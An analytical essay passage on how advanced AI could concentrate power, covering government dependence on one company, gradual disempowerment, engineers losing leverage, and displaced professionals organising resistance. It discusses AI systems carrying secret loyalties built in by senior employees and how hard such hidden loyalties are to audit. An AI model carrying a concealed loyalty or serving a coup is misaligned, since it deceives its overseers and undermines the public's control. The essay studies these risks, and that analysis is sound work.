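*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use AI internally, describes a case between a coup and a drift. A government might come to depend on one company's AI for its most important operations, which would give the company great power it had not planned to seize. The National Security Agency's reported use of Mythos despite the president's ban is a mild example.

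Having several rival AI developers makes a coup harder, because each can check the others. But in the theory of gradual disempowerment, competition pushes companies and governments to replace people, so more rivals could make things worse. Auditing models for hidden loyalties would not help with gradual disempowerment, since every system might be doing exactly what its owner wanted.

In *Why do we need social singularity*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) objects that such accounts leave out conflict. They describe processes that strengthen each other but few that counteract them, so they show society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He compares people's response to AI with a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. The expectation of powerful AI could likewise cause strikes, new laws or political upheaval well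 before the AI arrives, and different countries would react at different speeds.

Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipated this. They agree that people might notice, but doubt that people could coordinate, because the economic and cultural changes would weaken the political means of resisting. Events in 2026 give Jedlička some support, since officials restricted new models and employees resigned publicly. But those officials were worried mainly about security, and keeping a model from foreigners for a few weeks does little to preserve anyone's job or political influence.

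### What becomes of the engineers

Engineers could lose power as AI gains technical skill. If AI could have done the research at OpenAI in 2023, the staff's threat to leave with Sam Altman would have put much less pressure on the company, because it could have continued its research without them.

AI companies may be among the first to replace their own experts, because AI research happens mostly on computers and the companies have the best models. In the Prometheus scenario, Reeves dismisses his researchers before he does anything illegal, which also removes the people most likely to notice and report him. Forethought therefore recommends that employees keep their influence over AI development even after AI can replace them, and that human teams continue to control different stages of the work.

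The gains would go to the people who control the technology. Some might be engineers, but many would be executives, officials or large investors who could not build a model themselves. A president with an obedient AI workforce would need to know what to ask for, but might need little other technical knowledge.

A few engineers could still become more powerful even as the profession as a whole lost its influence. A ruler who cannot understand the AI is in the position of Weber's dilettante. He cannot easily tell whether it is loyal to him, so he has to trust someone who can check. That person might be the one who built a secret loyalty into it, and Forethought lists senior employees among those who might do this.

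The ruler could ask several engineers to check one another, or have one developer's AI examine another's. Either way, he would have to let some experts or rivals keep working, and so share some of the power he was trying to monopolise. Stalin had a similar problem with his engineers, but he could use informers to watch what they did. It is much harder to see why an AI system behaves as it does.

### Professionals with nothing to lose

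Displaced experts might fight back. Peter Turchin, who uses historical data to study why societies break down, compares workers with horses. The number of horses in the United States fell from 21 million in 1900 to 3 million in 1960 as cars and tractors replaced them. The horses did not rebel because horses have no social power. People have some, but Turchin argues that poor and angry masses seldom make a revolution by themselves. They need leaders and organisation from what he calls counter-elites, educated and ambitious people whom the established elite has shut out.

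Earlier machines mostly replaced people with little education, but AI threatens people with advanced degrees, who have the contacts and skills to organise. Turchin worries most about lawyers. Robespierre, Lenin, Castro and Gandhi all trained in law. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per 1,000 people in 1970 and 4 in 2010, and new graduates had split into two groups, with about a quarter starting on around $190,000 a year and about half on around $60,000. He cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44% of legal work, which would leave many more graduates with large debts and no career.

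This is a reason to doubt that people would lose their influence quietly, as in gradual disempowerment. But although Turchin's examples show that lawyers have often led revolutions, they don't show that unemployment among lawyers usually causes one. He accepts that the number of Americans in the most rebellious age group has been falling since the late 2010s, though he considers this less important than the surplus of graduates. That surplus may also grow more slowly than he feared if Kapoor and Narayanan are right that AI will be adopted slowly.

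Lawyers may also be better at politics than engineers. Soviet engineers failed to organise against Stalin, though technical people were prominent among later dissenters. An unemployed programmer today can organise online with thousands of others, and employers lose one of their main ways of keeping people quiet when those people lose their jobs.

The outcome may depend on which jobs AI automates first. If it replaces lawyers and programmers while the police and the army are still human, the people who lose their jobs will face a government whose soldiers might side with them, as the garrison of Petrograd joined the crowds in February 1917. If machines replace the soldiers first, the same people could organise just as well but achieve much less. AI has so far advanced faster in office work than in physical work, though drones already do some of the killing that used to need infantry.
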